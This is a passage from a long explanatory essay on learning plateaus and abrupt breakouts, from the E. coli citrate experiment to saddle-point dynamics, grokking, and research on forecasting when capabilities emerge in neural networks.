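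In the first of three experiments, the researchers let 72 restarted populations evolve under the original conditions for thousands of generations, and four began to use citrate. In the other two, they spread cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for colonies. Five of 340 cultures produced citrate users in one experiment, and eight of 2,800 did in the other. All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or another 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations.

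The team tested about 40 trillion cells in total, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. If every cell had been equally likely to produce a citrate user, the chance that all 17 would come from the later cells would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The later cells did not have a higher overall mutation rate, so something more specific had changed.

Even after potentiation improved the odds of a breakout, citrate use remained very rare. The later cells produced about one citrate user per 1.3 trillion cells, and a single flask takes roughly seven years to grow that many.

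A later paper, *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traces part of the potentiation to a mutation that helped the cells grow on acetate, which they release as waste while eating glucose. The mutation also happened to make citrate use easier later. Once cells could use citrate well, the mutation became harmful, and further mutations partly undid its effects.

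In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) put the *citT* mutation into cells from different points in the population's history and measured whether it helped them. It gave the ancestor a slight advantage, but other mutations available then brought much larger gains, so cells with the *citT* mutation would probably have been outcompeted. In some later cells the mutation was harmful. It became useful again only after further mutations, when adaptation to glucose had slowed and competition from other improvements was weaker. The breakout therefore became possible partly because the fitness curve was flattening.

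### Was the long wait an artifact?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained the same ability far more quickly. They made citrate the only food in some flasks, and in others they added a little glucose or glycerol but waited a week between transfers instead of a day, so that cells able to use citrate had much longer to benefit from it. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, the earliest after about 12 generations. Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users in six of twelve flasks within nine weeks, though these mutants grew only weakly. Cells without the *citT* gene never evolved the ability.

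Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's flasks was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They argued that the first step is usually the gain of several extra copies of *citT*. In Lenski's experiment, these copies help for only part of each day and are a burden once the cells return to glucose. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, agreed and added that cells lose such copies at a rate of around 1 percent per generation. Few of these early improvements would last long enough for the next step. On this view, the long delay came from brief, interrupted selection, and no earlier potentiating mutation was needed.

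Blount and Lenski replied that a trait can of course evolve faster under other conditions. They wanted to explain why only one of twelve populations kept under the same conditions had evolved the trait, and why that population's later cells evolved it more readily than its earlier ones. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, described the debate as "more about semantics than science".

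There is also a factual disagreement about whether potentiation was necessary, and the replays support Lenski's group. The replays compared early and late cells under the same conditions, so interrupted selection alone can't explain the difference between them. But the 2016 results show that potentiation mattered only because selection for citrate use was weak. Under a different feeding schedule, the unpotentiated ancestor evolved citrate use in nine weeks, while its descendants had taken fifteen years. The length of a plateau can therefore be a poor guide to the difficulty of the next step, because a change in conditions may shorten the plateau enormously.

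Lenski and Travisano had looked for a breakout of this kind, a new burst of evolution in a population that had almost stopped changing, in the first 10,000 generations. They found none, and suggested that twelve populations and 10,000 generations might be too few to see such a rare event. They also suggested that fitness had flattened either because no major improvements remained or because the remaining ones required several mutations and were hard to reach. Citrate use was one of these hard-to-reach improvements, and citrate had been in every flask from the first day. The population that evolved citrate use had adapted to glucose along much the same flattening curve as the other eleven, none of which had evolved it after thirty years.

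## Plateaus in small neural networks

A neural network's loss can stay flat for a long time during training, even though the network, unlike bacteria and bit-strings, doesn't need a mutation to improve. In the simplest networks, we can calculate how long the plateau lasts.

### Why training slows near a saddle point

The smallest network with a plateau has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so its output is $ab$ times the input. Suppose the correct output is $s$ times the input, and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights like this:

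$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab) \qquad\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

The constant $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and it serves as the unit of time.

How fast each weight changes depends on the size of the other. If both are zero, neither changes, even though the output is completely wrong. This is a saddle point because increasing both weights lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it. Changing only one leaves it unchanged.

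Suppose $s=1$ and both weights start at 0.001. At first they grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every $2.3\tau$. After the first tenfold increase, the output is one ten-thousandth of its correct value and the loss has fallen by 0.02 percent. After the second, the loss has fallen by 2 percent. The third brings both weights close to their final value of 1 and removes nearly all the remaining loss. The weights grew at a steady percentage rate most of the way, but the loss depends on their product, which was tiny until near the end.

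Large networks have saddle points too. Near an ordinary saddle point, the downhill slope is proportional to the distance from it, so a small displacement grows exponentially in the same way.

### The exact solution for a two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this calculation to linear networks with many inputs and outputs. A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a network with two layers of weights can't compute anything that one layer couldn't. But it trains very differently from a network with one.

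The solution divides the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. If a network learns the properties of living things, for instance, one mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. When the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights have a suitable arrangement, the modes don't affect each other, and each follows the two-weight equations above. With $a=b$ and $u=ab$ for the amount learned, these become

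$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

If $u$ starts at $u_0$, the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,E}{E-1+s/u_0}, \qquad E = e^{2st/\tau}$$

To find when the network has learned half the mode, set $u=s/2$. Then $2E = E-1+s/u_0$, so $E = s/u_0-1$, and taking logarithms gives

$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

For $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the half-way time is about $3.5\tau$. If $u_0$ is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, it doubles to $6.9\tau$. The rise itself doesn't get any longer. Between 10 and 90 percent learned, $E$ increases by a factor of 81 whatever the starting value, which takes $(\tau/2s)\ln 81$, or about $2.2\tau$. Smaller starting weights therefore make the breakout look more sudden only because the plateau before it is longer. These are the values for the smaller start:

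| Time | Share of the mode learned | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 100% |
| $2\tau$ | 0.005% | 99.99% |
| $4\tau$ | 0.3% | 99.4% |
| $6\tau$ | 14% | 74% |
| $7\tau$ | 55% | 21% |
| $8\tau$ | 90% | 1% |

The delay comes from having two layers. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this curve with the curve for a single-layer linear model, where no weight needs another to grow first. The single-layer model learns fastest at the beginning and slows as it approaches the answer. For $s=1$, its rise from 10 to 90 percent takes exactly as long as in the two-layer network, but it has no plateau.

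The formula also produces several plateaus in a row, because the network learns weak modes later. The first mode is 90 percent complete at $8.0\tau$, but a second mode of strength 0.5, also starting at 0.000001, doesn't reach 10 percent until $10.9\tau$. Between those times, the loss stays near 20 percent of its initial value.

Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items with 1,000 features each, which they generated from a branching tree. The solution closely approximated the learning curves of a linear network that started from small random weights. It also worked reasonably well for a network with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones. They warned that the match with the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

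Random starting weights don't have the special arrangement that the solution assumes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, proved that training can produce this arrangement in networks with uncorrelated inputs and small random starting weights in one layer. First, the weights turn toward the patterns in the data while the loss stays at its initial value. The time this takes doesn't grow as the starting weights get smaller. Then the modes grow large enough to affect the loss, strongest first, after a wait proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale. Martin and colleagues call the loss "a poor clock" because most of what decides the order of learning happens before the loss changes.

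### Plateaus from interchangeable units

A network can also get stuck because its hidden units, the neurons between input and output, do the same job. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. In 1995, the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla analyzed the resulting plateaus by training a student network on the correct answers produced by a teacher network. The student's units first become similar mixtures of the teacher's units. The error then stays flat until the student's units begin to specialize.

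Five years later, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari traced such plateaus to the geometry of the landscape. Their smallest example has one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = v_1\tanh(w_1x) + v_2\tanh(w_2x)$$

If $w_1=w_2$, the two units act as one unit with output weight $v_1+v_2$, so the network can improve only as much as a one-unit network could. Maleknia and Sato (2026) studied a version of this model with noisy data in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*. They point out that units with exactly equal weights can never separate under gradient descent, while units that differ even slightly can't become exactly equal in finite time. Random starting weights almost always differ, and the plateau lasts until that difference has grown.

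This growth has the same form as the growth of a mode. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyzes a student with two ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Under certain starting conditions, the time to break the symmetry depends logarithmically on the initial distance between the units. Adding input dimensions mainly lengthens this wait, and the descent that follows takes about the same time. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies networks whose units square their inputs. In these networks, the overlap between student and teacher units grows exponentially at a rate inversely proportional to the number of teacher units, so doubling that number makes the plateau about twice as long.

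### Learning in stages

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) combine these two causes in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They prove that a wide network can reproduce the solutions of every narrower network of the same type. The wide network copies the narrow one, and its extra units are either set to zero or split the contribution of an existing unit. If the gradient of the loss is zero at the narrow network's solution, it is also zero at the wide network's copy. The wide network can usually still reduce its loss by using the redundant units, so this point is a saddle.

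Training can therefore move through a series of saddle points. The network approaches the best solution that one unit can express, stays nearby while a second unit becomes useful, then drops toward the best two-unit solution, and so on. Each plateau ends with a more complex solution, though the kind of complexity depends on the network. For example, ReLU networks gain bends in their output, and attention networks gain attention heads, the parallel parts that decide which inputs to combine.

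The stages can stay separate for two reasons. In linear networks, the modes have different strengths, so the data determine their order. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's weights, small differences in the initial weights matter more. Suppose each unit's weight grows at a rate equal to its own square, and two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009. When the first reaches 1, the second is still below 0.009, so an initial difference of about 10 percent has grown to a factor of more than 100.

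This distinction leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in a linear network, but not in a simplified attention network. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the two largest are closer together. Adding hidden units to the linear network made almost no difference.

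A wider network also has fewer dead ends. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) studies the effect of splitting one hidden unit into two at a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse. Except in special cases, the minimum becomes a flat region containing saddle points, from which the loss can fall further. Extra units can thus turn a trap, like WERE in the word game, into a plateau.

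### Deeper networks and attention

In a chain of layers, the growth rate of each small weight depends on the product of all the others. With two layers, the weights grow exponentially. With three, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is much slower at first and much faster later.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds for deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. Suppose that the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at normal size. Let $\Gamma$ be the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and correct outputs. The time until the network escapes its first plateau scales as

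$$t_{\text{escape}} \sim \frac{1}{\Gamma}\times\begin{cases}1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3\end{cases}$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 thus leaves the escape time unchanged with one small layer, but multiplies it by 1.5 with two, by 10 with three and by 100 with four. Additional layers of normal size change only the constant factor in the formula. To test the formula, Rawal and DeWeese measured the escape time at one starting scale for each $r$ from 1 to 6, then used the formula to predict the times at other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the measurements.

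Their result also implies that networks don't always learn one feature at a time. In the single-output networks that the theory covers, all the features that the teacher contributes begin to grow together, in fixed proportions. A network can therefore leave its first plateau with several partly learned features. The theory doesn't cover tasks without a linear correlation between inputs and outputs, because $\Gamma$ is then zero.

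*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) found that the first escape from a saddle point is biased toward simplicity. Along the fastest escape route, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers, more strongly with depth. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studied later saddle points. It proved that a network that starts close enough to one stays near it for a long time, while its small weights keep their size but converge in direction. In the paper's experiments, the network then moved toward another saddle point. The paper uses these results in a training method that begins with one neuron per layer and adds neurons in promising directions.

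Attention networks also train in stages. According to *Focus and Dilution* (2026), a network with small starting weights stays near a simple structure for a long time, then departs abruptly in a new direction. In the first stage, whose length is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the weights that control what the network attends to stay near their starting size while other weights grow. Near the starting point, the slope of the loss with respect to these attention weights is almost zero.

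### Where the clean sequence breaks down

Most of these results require very small starting weights. If the two-layer solution with $s=1$ starts at $u_0=0.1$, the network has already learned 10 percent and reaches the halfway point after only $1.1\tau$. The rise is as fast as before, but there is no plateau. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that larger starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus. They expect that networks with large random starting weights will generally not move from saddle to saddle. Practical networks can still do so under some settings. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier experiments in which image networks, including transformers, had stepwise loss curves when researchers changed the starting scale or a related setting.

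Small starting weights aren't always enough to produce the staged sequence either. In networks with tanh units, the weights first come to point in one direction, as they do in linear networks, but the network doesn't then behave like a one-unit network because the units aren't exactly linear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks probably don't follow the staged sequence in general. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, though their results about where the saddle points lie also apply to deeper ones. Kumar and Haupt call the full sequence in deep networks, from the first saddle point to the end of training, an open problem.

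Steps can also disappear when there are so many that they overlap. Two modes with strengths 1 and 0.9, both starting at 0.000001, have half-way times of $6.9\tau$ and $7.6\tau$. Each takes more than $2\tau$ to rise, so the second is well under way before the first is complete, and the loss has one long fall with no plateau in the middle. Martin and colleagues proved a version of this for networks in which the numbers of inputs, outputs, hidden units and modes all grow together. The separate steps merge into a continuous front that moves from the strongest modes to the weakest. The initial plateau remains because even the strongest mode needs time to grow.

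Training need not jump between levels of performance just because there are saddle points between them. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and gradually increased a penalty on large weights. At five penalty strengths, the error jumped as the networks lost the ability to recognize particular digits. The researchers traced these jumps to saddle points, and three networks with different weights jumped at the same penalty strengths. But each error was measured after training had finished at that penalty strength, so a single training run with a fixed penalty need not show the same jumps.

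Linear networks can also fail to explain a plateau. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tested seven possible causes of a plateau on a small task and clearly ruled out six. A two-layer linear network never escaped the plateau, but the nonlinear network did. The exact solution is therefore a good guide to how a small component can grow unseen, but we can't use it to predict whether a given network will have such a component on a given task.

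### Timed breakouts

Breakouts on the Royal Staircase were memoryless, but in the linear network, the component that will end the plateau is present from the start and grows at a predictable rate. This is a timed breakout, meaning that its timing can be predicted from the component's size and the law of its growth.

An observer who can measure this component can forecast the breakout at any moment during the plateau by using the current value of $u$ in place of $u_0$ in the half-way formula. In the table above, $u$ is about 0.003 at time $4\tau$, so the half-way point is $2.9\tau$ away. The measurement can be rough, since an error of a factor of two in $u$ changes the forecast by only about $0.35\tau$.

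In principle the loss alone would be enough, because by then it has fallen by 0.6 percent, which a simulation without noise could detect. In ordinary training, each step uses a different small batch of data, and the resulting fluctuations can easily hide such a small trend. Average fitness on the Royal Staircase, by contrast, had no such trend.

Forecasting is harder with three small layers. Suppose their weights start at 0.001 and grow at a rate equal to their own square. They reach 0.1 after 990 units of time, but after 500 units they have only doubled. An observer who measured the growth rate at that point and assumed exponential growth would expect the weights to take another 1,960 units to reach 0.1, but they take only 490. A forecaster who measures the right component therefore also needs to know how its growth will speed up.

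Starting values also affect the timing of the breakout differently in the two cases. With two layers and $s=1$, starting a component ten times smaller delays its breakout by $1.15\tau$. With three small layers, starting the weights ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. The timing can therefore vary a great deal between training runs even if each run is deterministic once its starting values are set.

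Varying the noise in training can help show what kind of plateau a flat loss curve reflects. *Marginals Before Conditionals* reports that noisier training delayed the escape, by a factor of 3.6 when the noise came from the learning rate and 1.8 when it came from the batch size. This counts against chance barrier crossing on this task, because more noise should end the plateau sooner if escape depends on a random push over a barrier. Noise can also lengthen symmetry plateaus, and Maleknia and Sato cite an earlier finding that it can push similar units closer together.

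Sparse parity is a particularly useful comparison because networks can learn it without relying on luck, even though it seems to require luck. The network receives a string of $n$ bits and must output whether the number of ones among $k$ particular bits is odd. Knowing all but one of those bits is no better than guessing, much as an almost complete block adds nothing on the Royal Staircase. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a 2022 result in which ordinary networks learned sparse parities abruptly, after gradient descent had gradually amplified a faint signal about the relevant bits without a visible change in the loss. Nam and colleagues also predicted such breakouts. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on many parity tasks, some much more frequent than others, and fitted a simple linear-style model to the first skill the network learned. The model then closely matched when the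 remaining skills appeared.

In both cases the researchers knew which skills to look for. A developer training a large model usually doesn't know which combination of weights will matter next, and the right component may not have begun to grow. In the attention networks of *Focus and Dilution*, the attention weights barely change during the first stage, although a later stage depends on them. Theory can also fail to predict when a plateau will end. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves that a certain type of network has a long plateau, but its proof stops before the network leaves the starting region, so it doesn't show when the first large drop in loss occurs.

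## Grokking and hidden progress in algorithmic tasks

The best-known plateaus in neural networks occur in training on arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries of tables. One table gave the results of division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock. The network was trained on half the entries. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

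Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all of these entries correctly. On the other half, it was still little better than guessing after 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late, sudden generalization grokking. The loss on the unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so a developer watching it would probably have stopped training before the network generalized.

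### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers modulo 113 and worked out what it learned. The network soon memorized the training sums, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 steps.

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is called a frequency. The first layer supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for both inputs. The middle of the network combines them with a school trigonometry formula, in which $x$ and $y$ stand for the angles of the two inputs:

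$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The last layer then scores every possible answer $c$ by adding up cosines for several frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. With $k=14$, for example, an answer that is too large by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

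To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. The rest of the output was therefore slightly harmful noise.

### Two progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during a plateau and so shows a breakout being prepared. Nanda and colleagues built two of them from the five key frequencies and applied them to saved copies of the network from throughout training:

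- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the trigonometric method becomes good enough to work alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are missing. Removing them hardly affects a network that answers from memory, so this loss rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method.

The measures divide training into three phases:

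| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network builds the general method while still giving memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general method doesn't yet help on new sums because the memorized solution adds noise that obscures its output. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then removes the memorized solution because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights. The sudden rise in accuracy therefore comes from this cleanup, thousands of steps after the network began to build the general method.

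This is good evidence that a sudden jump in a score can come from gradual internal change, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the jump. Nanda and colleagues built both measures after they had analyzed the trained network and identified its five frequencies. An observer at step 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep or remove. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to predict when the transition will happen.

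Later work suggests that the measures don't transfer easily even to closely related cases. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have found that networks trained with different settings can learn different methods for the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two measures that don't require a full account of the network's method. One tracks grokking well for addition and the other for multiplication, so the observer still has to know which operation the network is learning to choose between them.

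### Why the wait is long, and when it disappears

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. When they plotted loss against this size, the training loss was typically L-shaped and the test loss U-shaped. Large weights thus fit the training data well enough, but only weights of intermediate size work on new data. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data quickly, but it does well on new data only after weight decay has shrunk the weights.

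A rough calculation shows what this implies. Once the network fits its training data, suppose that weight decay is the only thing changing the size of its weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the weights shrink by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. The time to shrink from the starting size $r_0$ to the size $r^*$ that works on new data is

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{r_0}{r^*}$$

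With the common settings $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, weights that start ten times too large take about 2,300 steps to shrink to the right size. With a tenth of the weight decay, they take 23,000. The starting size matters less, because weights that start a hundred times too large take only twice as long as those that start ten times too large.

Measurements roughly agree with the predicted effect of weight decay. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained networks on modular arithmetic at six levels of weight decay. Halving the weight decay made the plateau about 2.3 times longer, while the simple calculation predicts 2 times. Without weight decay, none of three runs left the plateau.

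Power and colleagues' million-step run is an exception, because they turned off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or other regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Nanda and colleagues cite a proposal that quirks of the optimizer can have a similar effect, which might explain the difference. Power and colleagues' run was also 25 times longer than Nanda and colleagues' main experiment.

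The amount of data matters even more. Power and colleagues trained a network on part of a table that combines rearrangements of five objects. When the training data covered 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the table from it made the median wait 40 to 50 percent longer. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent would make the wait roughly five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rises at nearly the same time.

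These results support the common objection that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of settings. Power and colleagues also had to choose the learning rate to within a factor of ten for the network to generalize at all. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking became weaker as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five. Liu and colleagues eliminated grokking on arithmetic tasks.

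Liu and colleagues produced grokking in models trained on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in much simpler models, including linear regression. But researchers can also induce grokking deliberately, as Miller and colleagues did by adding irrelevant inputs. Grokking is therefore possible in many systems, but these experiments don't show that it is common in ordinary training.

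The objection applies more to the long delay between memorizing and generalizing than to sudden improvement itself. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply partway through training.

### Sudden drops on fresh data

Language models train on much of their text only once or a few times, so experiments that train a network on new examples at every step are a closer model for them than grokking. In these experiments, performance on training and test data starts out equally poor, stays poor for a while, then abruptly improves on both at the same time. Memorization can't explain this plateau because there is no fixed set of examples to memorize.

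In Gopalani and Hu's sliding-sum network, for example, attention moved toward the right pairs of numbers while the loss was flat. Gopalani and Hu also found two signs of the plateau that can be detected without knowing the solution. Within about 50 steps, about 80 percent of the network's outputs matched the output that came right after them. The network's internal states at different output positions also came to point in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Both signs faded as attention improved.

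They then tested whether slow learning of attention causes the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster, while reducing it to a half or a fifth made the plateau longer. In another test, they gave a new network the finished attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent its input symbols), trained only the remaining parts, and saw no significant plateau. The plateau remained when they gave the network other finished parts without the attention weights. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the hidden quantity changed when the breakout happened.

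The same signs appear briefly in language models. In several sizes of Pythia, the similarity between internal states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another language model with public snapshots, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These models leave this early stage of training quickly, so it helps little in predicting when a particular skill will appear later.

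In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in a wider set of problems. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and finding routes through networks of points, and showed the models each example at most once. For each compute budget, they searched for the best model size and training settings. In six tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell quickly. Loss also dropped suddenly within single training runs. The jumps in these tasks therefore remained when loss was plotted against compute instead of training steps, though each task tested only one skill.

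During the slow phase, Naidu and colleagues searched the networks for quantities that a standard algorithm would need, such as the carry in addition. They used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. With these probes, they could recover several of the quantities, which they call quiet features, before the loss fell much. They suggest that the loss stays high because a network with only some of the necessary parts rarely produces a correct answer.

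To find out whether the networks use these features, they changed the internal activity just enough that the probe could no longer tell which value the feature had. For comparison, they made similar changes in random directions:

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after a random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | carry | 0.0000000008 | 0.031 | 0.0000000008 |
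| 16-bit addition | next digit of first number | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000009 |
| 32-bit addition | next digit of first number | 0.0000000001 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Most removals did far more damage than random changes. The exception in the second row shows that a probe can find a feature that the network doesn't need. The tests are of limited use for forecasting because the very low losses before removal indicate that these networks had already learned their tasks. They show that successful networks use quiet features, but not that the features' appearance during the plateau caused the later drop in loss. Gopalani and Hu test causation more directly by changing attention during training.

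Quiet features can also fade. At the largest compute budgets, the probes often detected them less accurately than at smaller budgets, perhaps because the networks had begun to represent the same information differently. Anyone who expected such a feature to keep growing could then mistake its decline for a setback, even when the network was succeeding at the task.

### Early alarms that don't give a date

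In 2026, several researchers tried to detect an approaching breakout during training, without first taking apart the finished network. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how strongly the landscape curves around the current weights. The method takes two random batches of data, $A$ and $B$, and makes one training step on each, first in the order $AB$ and then, from the same starting point, in the order $BA$. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the resulting weights and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the slopes of the loss on the two batches, the measure is

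$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

On an evenly sloping landscape, the order makes no difference and $D$ is zero. Xu's alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

Xu tested it on SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before grokking in nearly every run that grokked, and the remaining wait was between 17 and 98 percent of the total time to grokking. These are the results for three random seeds at one learning rate in each task:

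| Task | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets | 200 | 2,900 |
| Brackets | 200 | 4,400 |
| Brackets | 200 | 7,500 |

Two SCAN runs set off the alarm at the same step, but one then took six times as long to grok as the other. The alarm can therefore come very early and still be a poor guide to when grokking will happen. It may also go off when no grokking follows, since Xu reports that $D$ grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic runs that never grokked. Still, the curvature seems to play some part in grokking. Suppressing the related weight changes delayed or prevented grokking in all three kinds of task, though amplifying them sped it up in only two.

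Yang's measure has the same weakness. It uses only a network's hidden states, the internal activity that each input produces. It compares how widely these states are spread with how finely a simple clustering model can resolve them. The ratio of the two passes 1 when treating all the states as a single cluster becomes unstable. In a grokking run, the ratio was already above 1 at step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved. But in Yang's theory, a ratio above 1 only makes a change possible. The delay before that change can vary by orders of magnitude and grows without limit as weight decay approaches zero.

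Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested an alarm for grokking in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probability that a network gave to the correct answer on 100 training examples, and raised an alarm when a simple linear model could no longer describe how these probabilities were changing. In 17 test runs, the alarm caught four of the five that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the twelve that did not grok, so six of its ten alarms were false. A more sensitive rule caught all five but gave false alarms in eleven of the other twelve. On a second set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, the original rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs.

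### A forecast with a known precursor

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most precise forecasts so far. They concern the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on components called induction heads. Earlier work had shown that another component, which attends to the previous word, forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and 15 others that could not acquire the ability because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

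The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, a lead of about 15 percent of training. In runs where the precursor appeared earlier, the ability almost always appeared earlier too. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting a breakout that had already begun. None of the 15 other networks set off a false alarm.

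The 30 networks acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the breakout had been memoryless with an average wait of 6,500 steps, about a tenth of the runs would have acquired it within the first 700. This breakout was therefore timed, like those in linear networks, and an observer who knew which component to track could use it to estimate how close the breakout was.

Howe then tried to make the forecast fail in two ways. The first used an artificial language in which knowing the previous word helps to predict the next one even without repetition. The precursor now formed because it was useful by itself, and the alarm went off in all ten runs that could never acquire the ability. Requiring early traces of the ability as well as the precursor removed all ten false alarms, and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

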